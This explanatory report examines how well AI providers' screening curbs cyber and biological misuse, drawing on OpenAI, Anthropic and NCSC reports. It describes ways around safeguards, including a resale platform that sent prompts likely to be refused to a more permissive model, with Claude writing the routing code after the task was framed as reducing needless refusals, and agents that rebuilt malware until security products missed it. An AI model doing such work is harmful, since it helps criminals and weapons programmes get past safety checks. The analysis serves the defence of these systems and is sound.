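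OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra was the first model to meet the company's definition. In a supervised laboratory test, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and some common research tools, but no hints. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working exploit for a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release.

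OpenAI designed these tasks to check whether its safeguards interfere with useful defensive work, so the 2.4% does not measure an attacker's chance of success. The tasks provide little evidence about how well the safeguards stop someone who disguises a request or keeps trying.

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced help in that field. But vetting can also miss harmful work, and Anthropic's report contains an example. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have passed an identity check and described their work honestly. A trusted access programme would have to vet the institution as well as the applicant, which is roughly what OpenAI's biology programme does. OpenAI's threat model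 also includes vetted users who go beyond their approved scope.

### Ways around the provider

People may not need to use a provider's service through an account of their own, although everything so far assumes that they do. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave out any filter and retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. The frameworks' makers originally meant them for authorised testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to these frameworks combined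 with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

Three weeks earlier, the agency's annual review was less certain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements concern slightly different measures, so they don't necessarily conflict. The November finding also doesn't show how many attacks better screening could have stopped. No provider screens a privately run open model, but a reseller's traffic does eventually reach a provider.

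Anthropic's cases show several of these routes in use:

- Stolen access. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group took AI API keys from a company's software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider would have seen this as the key owner's traffic.
- Resold access. A platform gave dozens of life science researchers, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a prompt, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model.
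- Private models. A Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude and connected the software to it.
- Weaker models. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had less stringent safeguards than Anthropic's best models.

The resale platform also shows how these gaps combine. Claude wrote much of the code that routed prompts away from Claude, because the platform's developer had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Many honest developers ask for the same thing, and Anthropic documents how to set up a fallback.

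Attackers can switch to unscreened models, which limits what screening can achieve. If a provider blocked every harmful request to its best model, an attacker would lose only the difference in capability between that model and the best unscreened one. That difference is probably close to nothing for a phishing email, since a mediocre model can write a convincing one, but it may be very large for an exploit against a fully patched browser. Screening can achieve less as open models improve, unless the screened models improve at least as fast.

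### How providers found the misuse

Classifiers led to some of these discoveries but played little part in others. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Public information helped OpenAI in a case from October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the company linked ChatGPT accounts used to develop malware to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the accounts' owners had posted evidence of their activities in the groups' Telegram channel.

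| Misuse | Date | What the investigators had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that steals passwords and evades detection | Reported October 2025 | Posts in a criminal Telegram channel, according to OpenAI |
| A China-linked influence operation against critics and dissidents | Reported February 2026 | Tactics the user described to ChatGPT, which OpenAI matched with activity elsewhere online |
| Virus research through the resale platform | Found May 2026 | A grant application that Anthropic's biological classifier blocked, and the military institute named in it |
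| Guidance software for rockets in Yemen | Disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 | An internal investigation by Anthropic into suspected weapons work |

In the virus case, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with the requests. Anthropic investigated anyway and uncovered the whole platform. A company that treated the blocks as sufficient would have missed the platform.

The providers' reports have changed in tone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which counted over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, found people using AI to speed up old methods without gaining new offensive abilities. Less than a year later, Anthropic wrote that individuals were sustaining simultaneous attacks on many victims, which until recently would have taken a skilled team. In November, the NCSC took a view somewhere between the two. It saw faster, cheaper and more thorough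 attacks, but no weaknesses or tools that were new to a typical attacker.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study to 56.1% in the second, though they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed. They also chose the 832 accounts because enough was known about them to classify what they did. Because threat reports include only cases that somebody noticed, they are evidence that a kind of misuse happens but can't be used to work out what share of it a provider misses.

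Anthropic systematically searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its published cases meant any harm.

### Does access to a model help a novice?

None of these reports measures how much the model helped. A prompt that violates a usage policy can yield only information available in a library, while an answer that looks harmless might help the user fix a failing experiment. Measuring the model's contribution requires giving it to some people but not others and comparing their results.

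*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little relevant experience attempted harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. In the group with models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the group without. The trial therefore found no sign that models helped novices through the whole process.

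The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts working without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

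Together, the trials suggest that in 2025 models could supply the knowledge much more easily than the skill of using it in a laboratory. But participants in the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and later models are stronger in this area. OpenAI tests its models on 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures that are not available online. Astra answered 48% correctly, compared with 36.4% for a PhD specialist at the 80th percentile of the experts tested. Answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than repeating it successfully, so only a new laboratory trial could show whether novices get further with newer models.

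Anthropic believes its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

### Raising the cost of an attack

People who defend imperfect screening say it can hinder misuse even if it doesn't stop everyone. OpenAI expects a biological attacker to need help many times, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". The laboratory trial lends this some support. If novices mostly fail even with a model's help, a would-be attacker has to come back with many questions, and each gives the provider another chance to notice.

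The bird flu case is the best evidence that making misuse harder reduces the help a user gets. Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the riskiest requests, so the researcher spent weeks with two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with analysis and planning, and that a better model would have provided much more. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, based on reading the conversations, but its estimate fits what is known about those models' limits.

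Getting around a filter also takes effort away from the project itself. The resale platform's developer had to keep a second model available, disguise where traffic came from and register new identities after each ban, all of which leaves traces. Still, the developer was back within days of the first ban, and the researchers' work on the virus continued. An organised group with customers to serve could evidently manage the extra work, but it might deter a lone amateur altogether.

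The argument is weaker for software. A biological attacker has to get every step right with physical materials, whereas a software attacker can copy an exploit that works once and use it against thousands of targets. Repeated attempts also take little effort when a program makes them. One espionage group, which Anthropic's evidence links to Russia, used agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild it automatically until the products couldn't. Someone could presumably set up a similar loop to reword refused prompts, so a safeguard against cyber misuse has to detect repeated attempts as well as assess each one.

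Organisations can protect themselves without waiting for providers to solve this. The NCSC says that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the new frameworks are noisy enough to detect easily, at least for now. Patching a server protects it equally well whether the attacker uses a stolen Claude account or a privately run open model.
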